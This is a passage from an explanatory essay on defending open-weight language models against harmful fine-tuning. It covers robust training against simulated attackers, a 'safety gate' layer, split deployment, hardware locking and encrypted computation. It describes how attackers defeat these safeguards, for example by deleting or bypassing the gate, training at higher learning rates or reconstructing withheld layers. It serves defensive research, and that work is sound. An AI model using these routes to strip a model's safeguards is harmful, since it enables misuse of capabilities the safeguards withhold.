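ART sometimes helps against attacks that it does not simulate. On the SEAM version of Gemma, it cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 16% to 2%. But ART alone did nothing against fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8% of the time on the Llama model. A defender can't tell beforehand which other attacks a new simulated case will help against.

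Suppose a defender has simulated a set of attacks *S*, while *A* contains everything an attacker could do to the released model. The defender needs the worst result over all of *A* to be acceptable. Since *S* is only a part of *A*,

worst result over *A* ≥ worst result over *S*

Training against more cases can lower the right-hand side but may not change the left-hand side. Testing has the same limit, because each failed attack shows only that that particular attack failed.

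The set *A* is also far too large to work through. Ten learning rates, five optimizers, ten datasets, three objectives and ten ways of rewriting the weights already make 15,000 combinations, while TAR's designers simulated six attackers for biosecurity. Casper and colleagues suggest that a more diverse set might produce resistance that generalises, but that training a finished model may never fully remove some kinds of knowledge. Preparing for a specific weakness doesn't always protect against it, as Li and colleagues found with IMMA and CLAMP. ART simulates a wider range of attackers, but it still assumes that the real one will resemble one of them.

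### Keeping part of the model out of reach

Filtering and ART both leave the attacker with the complete model on a machine the attacker controls. The remaining proposals withhold something, and most rely on trusted hardware or a remote server, as the main alternatives to self-checking code did.

*Gradient Immunity* describes a release in which users can train nearly all the weights, but a small component, the Unidirectional Safety Gate, is meant to stay locked. The gate lets text through normally when the model runs and blocks harmful examples during training.

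The gate is an extra layer after the model's last ordinary one. Let *h* be the row of numbers that represents a word at that point. From a set of harmful examples, the defender computes a fixed matrix *W* that gives almost zero when multiplied by any of their rows. The gate then outputs

(*h W h*ᵀ) × *h*

The part in brackets is a single number, so the gate only rescales *h*, and a second added layer undoes the rescaling. During training, though, the gradient also passes backwards through the gate. Every term in that gradient contains *hW*, so the gradient is close to zero for a harmful example and the layers before the gate learn almost nothing.

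Suppose *h* has two entries and *W* keeps the second entry but sets the first to zero. A safe example with *h* = (3, 4) gives *hW* = (0, 4), and the number in brackets is 4 × 4 = 16. The gate outputs (48, 64), which the second layer divides by 16 to recover (3, 4). A harmful example with *h* = (3, 0.001) gives *hW* = (0, 0.001), so hardly any gradient gets through.

Small gradients can still grow as they travel back through the model, so the version in the experiments sets the gradient to zero when the length of *hW* divided by the length of *h* is below a threshold. In the example, the ratio is 0.8 for the safe text and about 0.0003 for the harmful text.

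Tests of the gate used Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three harmful datasets. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of the unprotected models to between 21.5% and 78%. With the gate, the rate was the same after fine-tuning as before, between 1% and 7%.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the defender had set the threshold high enough to block every example in the attacker's dataset. All the gradients were zero, so the attacker's training had no effect. On two datasets, all the safe examples still passed. On the third, BeaverTails, the gate also blocked 21% of safe examples in one model and 31% in the other, so harmless users would lose some of their training data.

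The gate still depends partly on how people train the model. In one experiment, the designers continued training the model on harmless text of an unfamiliar kind. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the gate kept working. At 0.00004, it still blocked all harmful examples but let only 59% of safe ones through. At 0.0003, it no longer blocked any harmful examples, because the training had changed the representations the gate relied on.

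A more serious problem is that the threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the gate, though these are the first attacks to expect on a hostile host. The two added layers cancel out when the model runs, so a copy without them would give the same answers and train normally. An unlocked gate is therefore about as secure as a registration check that depends on a single conditional jump. Its designers argue that removing a properly locked gate would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. As a possible lock, they trained one ordinary-looking block to do the combined work of the second added layer and the block after it, so that nobody could simply cut the gate out. They call this a preliminary feasibility check, so the blocking mechanism still lacks the lock it depends on.

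Developers could withhold some of the model's layers, rather than only a gate. In this split deployment, the withheld layers run on the developer's server and the rest run on the user's machine, so an attacker can't fine-tune or even run the whole model alone. But the two machines have to exchange data for every word the model writes, which slows the model down. An attacker can also try to reconstruct the withheld layers, which according to Casper and colleagues is easy if the withheld portion is small. Researchers don't understand well how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share that is withheld.

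Hardware locking ties a model to certified chips that run only approved software. Hardware attestation is a related technique in which a chip sends a remote party cryptographic proof of what it is running. A developer could use this proof to release a model's key only to machines that forbid harmful fine-tuning. This would restore a trusted component to the hostile host, but the machine's owner would still physically possess the chip.

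Encrypted computation needs no trusted chip. In homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted result. As a toy example, suppose the secret key is 7 and we encrypt numbers by multiplying them by the key, so 3 and 5 become 21 and 35. Someone who doesn't know the key can add these to get 56, which the key holder divides by 7 to get 8. Real schemes are far more secure and also handle multiplication. A developer could publish an encrypted model for which only the developer can encrypt inputs, so users would have to send each prompt to the developer first. Existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, while the models people worry about have billions or more. Rosati and colleagues also mention functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder compute one chosen function of the encrypted data and learn nothing else.

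| Release | What the attacker must be unable to do | What users give up | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidirectional Safety Gate | Remove or replace the locked part | Control of that part, and some harmless training data | Gate tested on models of up to 14 billion weights; lock preliminary |
| Split deployment | Reconstruct the hidden layers | Running the model offline or privately changing all of it | Exists, mostly for small devices and user privacy |
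| Hardware locking | Break into the chip | Choice of machine and software | Used for ordinary software; proposed for open models |
| Homomorphic encryption | Break the encryption or get the key | Independence from the developer, and speed | Works for small models only |
| Functional encryption | Break the encryption | Inspecting or changing the weights | Suggested for future research |

With split deployment, hardware locking or homomorphic encryption, users can't independently run the full model, so Casper and colleagues don't count these as open-weight releases in the usual sense. They discuss these methods as intermediate steps that would let a developer watch how people use a model before releasing all of it. The protection ends once the full weights are public. A developer who keeps the restrictions permanently gets more security but gives up much of the open research and local control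 that are the reasons for releasing weights.

### Accidents and low-budget misuse

A defence that a skilled attacker can defeat may still be useful against other people. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, from a security regime, in which motivated attackers have varying skill and budgets. In the safety regime, a user might accidentally remove a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for customer service, or reward unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning. Making these accidents harder to cause also helps developers act responsibly and avoid liability.

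The assumption behind self-destructing models is much more reasonable when people aren't trying to defeat the trap. They will mostly use common tools with recommended settings, which a defender can simulate, and they have no reason to rewrite the weights or look for a training objective that avoids a collapse. Similarly, self-checking code can still use a checksum to detect a damaged file on a machine where nobody has set up the memory split.

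Collapse is less clearly the right response to an accident. A company whose training data happens to include some harmful text would probably prefer a model that ignores the text to one that stops working. The collapse would at least be obvious, and the company could clean its data and start again from the original download. SEAM, which resisted mixed data without collapsing, would probably handle this case better than TAR.

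Low-budget misuse lies between the two regimes. Someone who follows a published recipe with its default settings may end up with a broken model and give up. Rosati and colleagues expect that even a large increase in training costs would deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a state that wants to develop weapons.

Even this benefit may not last, because a low-budget attacker can download a copy that a more capable attacker has already modified, much as people download cracked programs. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A collapse defence can delay the first successfully modified copy of a new model, but it doesn't stop people from downloading that copy later.
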